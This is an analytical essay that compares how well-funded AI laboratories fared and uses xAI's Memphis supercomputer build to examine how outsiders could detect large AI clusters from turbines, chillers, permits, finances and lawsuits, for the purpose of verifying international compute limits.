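Inflection AI shows that an entrant can come close to the frontier technically and still not last. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. It raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. In March 2024, Inflection, which had about 70 employees, reported that its model reached more than 94% of GPT-4's average score with 40% of the training compute. GPT-4 was then a year old, and Anthropic had released Claude 3 Opus three days earlier.

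Less than two weeks after that announcement, Suleyman and Simonyan left for Microsoft and took most of the staff with them. Microsoft paid Inflection $650 million to license its technology, and the money went to reimbursing investors. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had about a million daily users, far too few to pay for the next generation of training runs.

Microsoft's results are a useful test of moving a team, because the group was nearly intact and Microsoft was one of the richest companies in the world. Seventeen months later, it released MAI-1-preview, which was trained on about 15,000 H100s and ranked 13th on LMArena. If a working team and a rich owner were enough, the model would probably have ranked higher. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI may partly explain the result, since until October 2025 it limited how large a model Microsoft could train on its own, an unusual constraint. But a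 year after that limit ended, Microsoft still had no model in the top six on Artificial Analysis's index.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. About two thirds of its first 30 employees came from OpenAI, and it raised $2 billion within five months. Co-founder Tulloch left for Meta that autumn. Two more co-founders, Metz and Barret Zoph, returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and by August Metz had moved to Meta and Zoph to Google. The company's first product, Tinker, helps customers adapt open-weight models that other laboratories have trained. This is a reasonable business, but it doesn't require the company to train a frontier model.

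Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, had about $3 billion and 50 employees by mid-2025, or about $60 million per employee. Meta tried to buy the company that year. Sutskever refused, and Meta hired his co-founder Daniel Gross instead. The company plans to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence, so there are no test scores by which to judge it. In July 2026 Nvidia planned to invest $5 billion and help expand the startup's computing power about tenfold. Either Nvidia, a well-informed supplier, still believed in Sutskever, or it wanted another large customer.

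Two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024. The company raised $2 billion in October 2025, when it had about 60 employees. It wanted to build open-weight models in the United States that could compete with the best Chinese ones. A year later, the highest-scoring open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index were still Chinese.

Project Prometheus started in November 2025 with $6.2 billion, some of it from Bezos, and had hired more than 120 people by the end of the year, including researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta. Its goal is to use AI in designing and manufacturing computers, cars and aircraft. Success in this work might not show up on tests of general ability.

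Moonshot AI gets less attention than other well-funded entrants, but it fits the rule and has done better than most of them. Yang Zhilin founded it in Beijing in March 2023, the same month xAI was founded. Less than a year later, it raised about $1 billion, mostly from Alibaba. US export controls restricted the chips it could buy. In November 2025, its Kimi K2 Thinking came close to the best American models on several tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro now scores two points higher than Muse Wonder and leads all other models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks.

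Moonshot's result is hard to explain by capital, since the company has had a small fraction of Meta's. Distillation may have contributed. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also uneven, scoring 37% on a difficult exam where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. Learning partly from rivals' answers could well make a model strong on familiar kinds of work and weaker on hard questions, but so could any small laboratory's need to concentrate on a few areas.

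### Anthropic started with a team

Anthropic, by contrast, had an experienced team before it raised capital. Its seven co-founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, and several of them had built GPT-3 together, completing one of the largest training runs of the time. Tom Brown was the lead author of the GPT-3 paper. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had helped work out how a model's loss falls as its size, data and computing power grow, which lets a team predict the results of a large run from small ones.

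Anthropic's founders had much less money than later entrants. The company raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in April 2022, together about 12% of what xAI raised in a single round two years later. Most of the billions from Amazon and Google came in late 2023 or later, after Anthropic had a product. All seven co-founders were still at Anthropic in early 2026, and in October its Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on the new index.

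But Anthropic took 38 months to release Claude 3 Opus, its first model to lead the field. It could have looked faster, because it finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back until the following March. It also needed capital eventually, and Amazon alone had committed $4 billion by the time Claude 3 Opus appeared.

The comparison also unfairly favors Anthropic, which is included because it succeeded. Other groups left big laboratories together and did worse. Several Google researchers helped found Adept in 2022. It raised more than $400 million, but stopped trying to build its own general models in 2024, when much of its team went to Amazon. Thinking Machines also began largely as a group that left OpenAI.

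Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over a shared concern about safety there, which a rival's money couldn't easily resolve. Nobody was offering researchers a billion dollars in 2021, so a similar team today would have to stay together despite offers that Anthropic's founders never faced in their first years.

### The entrants side by side

"Competitive" here means close to the best models on sale at the time. Time is measured from the Scale deal for Meta and from founding for the others.

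| Laboratory | Early capital | Staff | Months to a competitive model | Main departures | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | $12 billion by end of 2024 | 11 founding researchers; many hundreds later | 23 | All 11 co-founders | Behind the leaders; rents chips to rivals |
| Meta's new laboratory | $14.3 billion for Scale stake, plus pay and data centers | About 3,000 after the 2025 cuts | 15, in limited preview | Tulloch, LeCun, infrastructure veterans | Muse Wonder 14 points below the October leader |
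| Moonshot AI | About $1 billion in early 2024 | About 300 | 32 | None well known | Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 points below the October leader |
| Inflection AI | $1.5 billion | 70 | Nearly, after 24 | Two of three co-founders and most staff | Sells AI to businesses |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion | About 30 at launch | None yet | At least three co-founders | Sells a tool for adapting models |
| Safe Superintelligence | $3 billion | 50 in mid-2025 | Not trying to sell one | One of three co-founders | Expanding with Nvidia's help |
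| Reflection AI | $2 billion | About 60 in late 2025 | None yet | None well known | Behind Chinese open-weight models |
| Project Prometheus | $6.2 billion | 120 in late 2025 | Different aim | None well known | Working on engineering and manufacturing |
| Anthropic, for contrast | $0.7 billion by mid-2022 | About 160 in mid-2023 | 38 | No co-founder by early 2026 | At or near the top |

### Patterns in a small sample

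Three of the eight well-funded entrants produced a competitive model. If we treat the eight as independent draws from a larger population, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 9% to 76%, so the count alone is nearly useless. Some patterns in how the laboratories fared are more informative.

Funding doesn't predict the ranking well. Moonshot is slightly ahead of Meta, and xAI reached almost the same score as Meta in the summer with much lower capital spending. A laboratory evidently needs a lot of capital, since all three winners had at least a billion dollars early on and Anthropic soon needed billions too. Beyond that, more money seems to speed up a laboratory's progress more reliably than it puts the laboratory in the lead.

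None of the three has held a lead for long. xAI and Meta each came within a couple of points of the best models, but the leaders then released something better. In 2025 and 2026, a well-funded entrant could catch up once. The two laboratories at the top of the index in October, Anthropic and OpenAI, had both been training large models for at least four years.

The most striking pattern is high turnover among founders. Inflection, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines had twelve co-founders in total, and at least six had left by the autumn of 2026. Including xAI, but not Musk, the count is 17 of 23. News coverage exaggerates the turnover a little because reporters don't write about researchers who stay, but the record is still far worse than Anthropic's.

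Rich entrants are partly responsible for one another's losses. Meta took people from Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, and OpenAI took two of Murati's co-founders before losing them to Meta and Google. Tulloch's move to Meta helped one entrant at another's expense and did not increase the number of people who could do his job. An entrant hiring without such competition might therefore do better than any of these eight did, and ten hiring at once would probably do worse. But these moves also spread know-how, which makes it easier for the next laboratory to catch up and harder for any of them to stay ahead.

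The sample can't show what capital does without purchased expertise, because all eight laboratories hired experts from the start and most of their founders came from OpenAI, Google or Meta. Investors were unlikely to give a billion dollars to people with no record in the field. The sample also leaves out everyone who wanted to build frontier AI but couldn't raise the money.

Nvidia invested in xAI, Inflection, Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence and Reflection, so these entrants weren't independent of one another. All five shared an investor that also decides who gets scarce chips.

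It is also too early to call several of them failures. As of December 2026, Thinking Machines is 22 months old and Project Prometheus is 13 months old, while xAI took 23 months to release Grok 3. Reflection is older, but it has had its $2 billion for only 14 months. Safe Superintelligence is two and a half years old. At that age, Anthropic had released Claude, but Claude was still well behind GPT-4.

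## What outsiders could see of the spending

An agreement to limit frontier AI would depend on someone finding a new cluster before it finished training a model. xAI's Memphis project partly tests how early outsiders can do that. The people involved kept the project quiet for the first few months, but Musk told the public a good deal about it once work was well under way.

### How long the Memphis project stayed secret

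Musk's team chose Memphis in March 2024 after a few days of talks. The chamber of commerce, local utilities and contractors negotiated under non-disclosure agreements, according to Forbes' *Inside Elon Musk's Mad Dash To Build A Giant xAI Supercomputer* (2024). The leaders of Memphis's electricity and water utility signed them too, even though it is publicly owned, according to MLK50's *Memphis leaders celebrate xAI, but will its burden go unchecked* (2024). The utility's records listed the factory's occupant as CTC Property LLC, a company incorporated in Tennessee that March.

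These measures kept the project out of the news for about two months. In May The Information obtained a presentation in which Musk told investors about a planned supercomputer but not its location. The chamber announced the project on 5 June, and its president, Ted Townsend, said xAI had been working with Memphis officials since March, according to Quartz. Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, the district's city council member, first heard of it on the television news that evening, according to Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024).

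Townsend wouldn't give the location, citing "global security concerns". The Greater Memphis Chamber's press release, *Velocity Meets Potency* (2024), mentioned only a former manufacturing facility. Within about a day, Hardiman (2024), the local reporter who covered the announcement, identified the site as the old Electrolux factory in *Elon Musk-founded xAI to build 'gigafactory of compute' in Memphis*. 512 Pixels, a blog by a Memphis resident, relayed Hardiman's finding that mysterious renovations had been going on there for several weeks. Passers-by could have seen the work in May, but factory renovations are an ordinary sight.

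On 7 June, The Daily Memphian's *Other Musk companies could consider Memphis; supercomputer will use 100K Nvidia chips* (2024) cited an anonymous source for the number of chips. *Memphis xAI to be complete in late July, early August* (Surrett and Hardiman, 2024) reported that construction was half finished by 2 July. Two weeks later, the utility gave Forbes the name CTC Property, but Forbes couldn't confirm that the company was Musk's. The table counts days from the start of xAI's lease on 22 March 2024.

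| Day | What outsiders learned | State of the project |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | That the project existed, and soon afterwards where | Renovation under way |
| 77 | The plan for 100,000 chips | Turbines arriving |
| 117 | The name CTC Property | Server racks in the building |
| 157 | A count of 18 gas turbines | A week before Musk called the cluster online |
| 230 | Approval of 150 megawatts from the grid | First 100,000 chips running |
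| 287 | An application to license 15 turbines | Expansion toward 200,000 chips |
| 398 | Thermal images of more than 30 running turbines | Grok 3 already released |

Outsiders had about three months' notice before Musk declared the cluster complete, but only because xAI and the chamber chose to announce it. Without the announcement, the turbines would probably have revealed the site within weeks. At least 16 had arrived by 12 June, according to Pallone (2026), a letter to Musk from the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees energy.

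The second site attracted attention earlier in its construction. According to The Daily Memphian's *Colossus*, contractors were felling pines around an empty warehouse near the state line in late February 2025, and the public didn't yet know why. But the buyer was CTC Property, which reporters had suspected for seven months of belonging to xAI. xAI used another affiliate, MZX Tech LLC, for its Mississippi property. MZX bought the Southaven power plant in July 2025, but SemiAnalysis published an account of xAI's plans for it two months later.

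### From turbines to chips

An outsider who knows how much power a site can use can estimate how many chips it holds. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts on its own. With its share of the server, network and cooling, it needs roughly 1.4:

100,000 chips × 1.4 kilowatts = 140 megawatts

The construction figure of 130 megawatts left out cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates data center size, adds 14% to server power for other computing equipment. It then adds 40% by default for cooling and electrical losses, or 20% for the biggest cloud companies. If a cautious engineer started from a server's maximum rating of about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, this method would give about 200 megawatts, though real demand would normally be lower.

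The Memphis utility compared 150 megawatts to the electricity used by 100,000 homes. Its customers' total demand normally peaks at 3,000 megawatts in summer, according to WREG, a local television station, so a 140-megawatt cluster would add nearly 5% to the city's peak load. A utility would have to know about a draw that large, but it can agree not to tell anyone, as Memphis's did.

xAI's turbines made the cluster partly independent of the grid but left something to count. In August 2024 lawyers from the Southern Environmental Law Center found 18 turbines in commercial satellite images. They described them to the county health department in Memphis Community Against Pollution's *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024), a letter for four local and environmental groups. Four of the turbines were 16-megawatt units whose make and model anyone could see from the property line. The lawyers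 couldn't identify the other 14 and used a reported capacity of 2.5 megawatts each:

(4 × 16) + (14 × 2.5) = 99 megawatts

The grid could supply between 8 and 50 megawatts more that summer. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the total power would support a cluster of 76,000 to 106,000 chips. An outsider who had never heard Musk's figure of 100,000 could therefore have come close to it a week before the cluster was officially online.

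The estimate is uncertain because the 2.5-megawatt figure for the small turbines came from a news article, which had taken it from an X user's reading of satellite images. If the turbines were 5-megawatt units, the same calculation would give 101,000 to 131,000 chips.

Later counts would have misled an analyst more. By the end of March 2025, the law center had counted 35 turbines with a combined capacity of about 421 megawatts, according to Measured AI. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that capacity could run 300,000 H100s, but the site had about 200,000 chips. Power plants need spare machines for breakdowns and maintenance, and turbines seldom run at full output, so capacity is more useful as an upper limit than as an estimate.

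### What the official records missed

Most data centers need air permits, if only for their backup generators, and applications often give the size and number of the machines. But when the law center asked the county for documents in July 2024, the county replied that it had no permit applications for the address and no notes of meetings about xAI, although at least 16 turbines were already there. xAI applied for its first turbine permit on 3 January 2025, nearly seven months after those turbines arrived and four months after Musk announced that the cluster was running.

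Grid records would have been even more misleading at Colossus 2. In July 2025 the Memphis utility, MLGW (2025), said that it supplied about 0.5 megawatts to the address and was not powering the supercomputer. That is enough for a few hundred chips, but a month later SemiAnalysis could see cooling equipment there for more than 100,000. The rest of the power came from Southaven, nearby in another state, where MLGW had no reason to keep records. Engineering permits did show planned transmission lines between the two sites, according to OODA Loop's *Elon Musk gambles billions in Memphis to catch up on AI*.

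xAI also avoided a review by not asking Memphis for tax breaks. As Radio Free's *Inside the Memphis Chamber of Commerce's Push for Elon Musk's xAI* (2025) explains, an application would have brought in government bodies and elected officials, some of whom instead learned about the project from the news. In Atlanta, X and xAI did take a property tax discount, worth about $10.1 million. Fortune (2025) obtained the agreement through a records request and found that the two companies had already bought $700 million of equipment.

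Tax records are useful for sites like the one in Atlanta, which an analyst could easily miss in a satellite image because it is so small. At Epoch AI's rate of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks, the site's $700 million pays for about 27 megawatts.

Access to records also varies by place. NPR asked the Memphis utility for its seven contracts with xAI, and the utility refused because the person asking wasn't a citizen of Tennessee. An international inspector relying on public records would have had the same problem.

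### Hot turbines and court papers

Ordinary photographs show how many turbines a site has but not how many are running. In spring 2025 local officials said xAI was operating only 15 turbines at Colossus 1. The Southern Environmental Law Center then flew over the site with a thermal camera, which records heat, and found more than 30 running, more than twice the officials' figure, according to its *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*.

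Reporters later did the same in Mississippi with a drone. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* dates the footage to late January 2026, when 27 turbines were parked at Southaven. Outsiders still can't tell from a hot turbine whether the cluster is training a model, serving users or testing its wiring.

A lawsuit over the turbines produced far more information than the pictures. Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant* reports that the civil rights organization sued xAI and MZX Tech in April 2026 over the 27 turbines, which had no air permits. Pallone used the court documents to reconstruct how the fleet had grown. In August 2025, xAI's consultant told Mississippi regulators that the company planned 16 temporary turbines. There were 18 by the end of that month, 27 by early January, 57 by May and at least 60 in June, with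 a total capacity of about 1,445 megawatts.

The defendants also told the court that Colossus 2 and a nearby third building held about 550,000 chips, which ran Anthropic's and Google's models as well as Grok. According to Scientific American, a Pentagon official described Grok's value for national security in a sworn declaration. Satellite images could not have revealed any of this. But the suit came more than seven months after the first turbines reached Southaven and about three months after Colossus 2 opened, so it helped establish what had been built but came too late to stop it.

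Even members of Congress struggled to learn more. In a February 2026 letter, the Memphis congressman complained that important details had emerged late and asked xAI for a full list of its turbines (Office of Rep. Cohen, 2026). Pallone was still asking for such a list in July.

### Counting chillers

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip becomes heat, which large sites release through machines outside the building. To distinguish a data center from a warehouse, Epoch AI looks for a combination of rectangular units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that chillers make the largest sites hard to hide.

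An analyst first counts the cooling units and measures their fans. A model fitted to the specifications of several hundred products then estimates how much heat each unit can remove, and the analyst divides the total by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies. What remains is the power of the computing equipment, and from this one can estimate the chips:

chips = computing power / (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the server and network)

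SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2, with about 200 megawatts of cooling capacity. Each chip in a GB200 rack is rated at about 1.2 kilowatts, or about 2.1 with Epoch's overhead factor of 1.74. At that rate, 200 megawatts is enough for about 96,000 chips, or slightly fewer after allowing for other heat. SemiAnalysis estimated 110,000, the same number SpaceX later reported for the first cluster there.

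Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues gave no margin of error with their estimate, but Epoch AI expects its own estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. Applied to the Colossus 2 image, that margin gives a range of about 140 to 280 megawatts, or 68,000 to 134,000 chips. That is precise enough to tell a huge cluster from a small one, but not to check compliance with a limit of, say, 100,000 chips.

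Epoch AI's published tests are encouraging. Epoch AI estimated that seven towers at a Google site in Omaha provide 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. In other cases, its model gave 77% to 118% of the reference value. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using that reference data, so errors may be larger at new sites. Product specifications alone would allow an error of a factor of two in either direction.

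Estimates of a data center's power based on its cooling equipment can be badly wrong if the equipment is misidentified. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was implausible for its size, because it had treated air-cooled condensers as evaporative towers. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Few outsiders could catch such mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that SemiAnalysis sells its model rather than publishing it, and that Epoch AI hasn't explained in detail how it reads satellite images.

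Outsiders can also use images to correct exaggerated claims. When Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, Epoch AI found only about 350 megawatts of cooling there, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. SpaceX later gave a figure of one gigawatt for all the Colossus buildings combined.

The published numbers are still not quite consistent. At 1.9 kilowatts each, the 550,000 chips in the court papers would need more than a gigawatt, but Measured AI lists about 700 megawatts for the two buildings that held them. The power figure dates from March 2026 and the chip count from the later lawsuit, so some chips may have arrived in between. Others may have been in place without enough power to run.

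xAI disclosed the types and numbers of chips at both Colossus sites. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, this makes outside estimates for those sites more reliable than most.

### Investors, suppliers and recruits

Fundraising announcements were some of the earliest public signs that a company planned a large cluster. In May 2024, before the public knew about its Memphis data center, xAI said it had raised $6 billion. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including the building. At that rate, $6 billion would pay for about 160 megawatts, or some 120,000 H100s. That is close to the size of the first Memphis cluster, though partly by luck, because xAI also had to pay salaries and could lease equipment. Still, when a company raises that much, an inspector should ask where the chips will go.

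Suppliers revealed more, often deliberately. In June 2024 Musk named Dell and Supermicro as the makers of the server racks, and both had reason to publicize the order. Solaris, the turbine company, is listed on the New York Stock Exchange, so it has to tell investors about its largest customers. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis used Solaris's reports to work out xAI's power plans for Colossus 2, at least eight months before SpaceX's prospectus became public.

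The prospectus gave more detail, including the AI segment's capital spending, chip leases and contracts with rivals, but it came out after most of the equipment was running. At Epoch AI's rate per megawatt, the $20.4 billion that the segment spent from January 2025 to March 2026 would buy about 540 megawatts of new computing equipment. The Colossus sites grew by roughly 750 megawatts, and xAI's low construction costs may explain part of the difference. The accounts would therefore have given a fair idea of the scale, but xAI didn't have to publish them while it was private, and a government program might never publish any.

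Outsiders learn less about a particular building from hiring. In September 2024, just after Musk announced that Colossus 1 was online, xAI had 37 job listings, most of them in California. Reporters notice when well-known researchers change employers, so they would notice a group leaving for an unnamed project. A government could avoid much of this attention by hiring people who had never published or by reassigning its own staff. Former employees might be more useful than job listings, since they can describe what a cluster is for.

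### A project that wanted to hide

Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its public database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest isn't necessarily secret, since Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, and leaves out most that opened before 2024. It also finds many sites through news and company announcements. A hidden project wouldn't provide these, so Epoch AI would surely be less likely to detect one than its coverage suggests.

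Intelligence agencies can use more than public sources. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to detect unauthorized data centers or training runs. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected country: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Memphis left traces that nearly all of these could have picked up. The other five are three kinds of inspection (of data centers, chip factories and AI developers) and two methods that rely on the chips to report their location or use. The paper also discusses how a country might evade each method.

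A hidden project could simply be smaller and slower. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and at 40% utilization it delivers 4 × 10¹⁴. Using Epoch AI's estimates of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for Grok-2 and 4 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, the final training runs would take this long:

| H100s | Power | Grok-2's training | Grok 3's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 9 days | 4 months |
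| 10,000 | 14 MW | 3 months | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 2.4 years | 32 years |

The Electrolux factory's existing power supply, 15 megawatts by Buntz's account, could have run 10,000 chips without turbines. With those chips, the final training run for a model as good as Grok-2 or the original GPT-4 would have taken about three months. If experiments took nine times as much computing as the final run, as one estimate for OpenAI suggests, the whole program would take about two and a half years. A latecomer might need fewer experiments because others have published so much.

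Whether that matters depends on the limit governments want to enforce. If they worry only about models that need at least as much computing as Grok 3, a violator has to either build something conspicuous or wait for years. A stricter limit is much harder to police from outside. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s draw about 22 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to distinguish the site from an office building, so governments would have to track the chips from the factory onwards.

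Sales records alone wouldn't reliably show who ends up with the chips. Nvidia's original order for the H100s that Musk redirected from Tesla to xAI would have listed Tesla as the buyer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and checks that rely on personnel, so that a violator has to defeat several of them. It cautions that some of the technology doesn't exist yet.

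Scattering a cluster over several sites would make each one less visible, but the owner would need more leases, suppliers and staff, and fast links between buildings. If each of ten small sites had an independent 5% chance of discovery in a year, the chance that someone would find at least one would be about 40%. One discovery might also lead to the others through a shared contractor. Scattering seems to help most against satellites and least against informants.

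Building abroad could hide the spending better, depending on the country. Local officials in Memphis signed confidentiality agreements, but council members, neighbors and journalists could still talk, and environmental groups could demand documents. A government that can silence all of them would remove most of the evidence described above. Epoch AI notes that Chinese substations are often inside rectangular buildings, which removes one of the three visual signs it looks for. A foreign site would still need imported chips, unless the country made its own.

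Renting chips may be the easiest way to avoid detection by satellite. Colossus 1 looked much the same before and after Anthropic moved in, and Epoch AI says it often can't tell who uses a data center or how much of it they use. At the price per chip in Anthropic's original contract, 10,000 chips would cost $38 million a month, or about $115 million for the three months in the table, which a shell company could pay. The landlord would know that an unfamiliar customer was running one large job for months, so requiring landlords to check and report such customers would probably reveal more than adding another satellite.

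### Which shortcuts made xAI conspicuous

The turbines saved xAI perhaps eight months at Colossus 1, but they also made the company more visible to outsiders than anything else it did. People could see them from the road and smell the exhaust, and the missing permits gave lawyers a reason to count them. Waiting for grid power would have drawn less attention, though xAI's request for it was still public. *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (Louisville Public Media, 2024) reports that the Tennessee Valley Authority's board discussed the request at a public meeting in November 2024. A company that settled for 70,000 H100s could have stayed just under 100 megawatts and avoided going before the board.

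Reusing a factory saved time and helped with concealment. When a project is built on undeveloped land, satellite images show the clearing and then the roofs, and Epoch AI uses both to track progress. Colossus 1 went into an existing building in an industrial district, where people expected to see trucks and heavy electrical equipment. The first obvious changes were the turbines, chillers and, later, rows of batteries outside.

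Skipping tax breaks and permits also saved time and kept paperwork out of public view for a while. Forgoing the tax breaks seems to have caused few problems later, but skipping the permits backfired because it led to the flights, the drone footage and a federal lawsuit in which xAI's side had to describe its equipment. An owner who wanted secrecy would have done better to apply for permits under a dull company name and describe the site as something else.

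Suppliers noticed xAI's orders because they were both large and rushed. An outsider can learn little from an ordinary order for chillers or turbines, but xAI's orders took up a large share of what rental companies had. Spreading them over three years and several buyers would have hidden them better, but would have sacrificed the speed xAI was paying for.

Much of the publicity was voluntary. Musk posted the cluster's size and completion date himself, xAI released photographs of its racks, and Colossus 2 has "MACROHARD" on its roof in giant letters. This attention helped xAI impress investors, suppliers and recruits. A secret project could have trouble assembling a good team even if it hid its buildings, because experienced researchers would have to join a laboratory they couldn't check or discuss with former colleagues.
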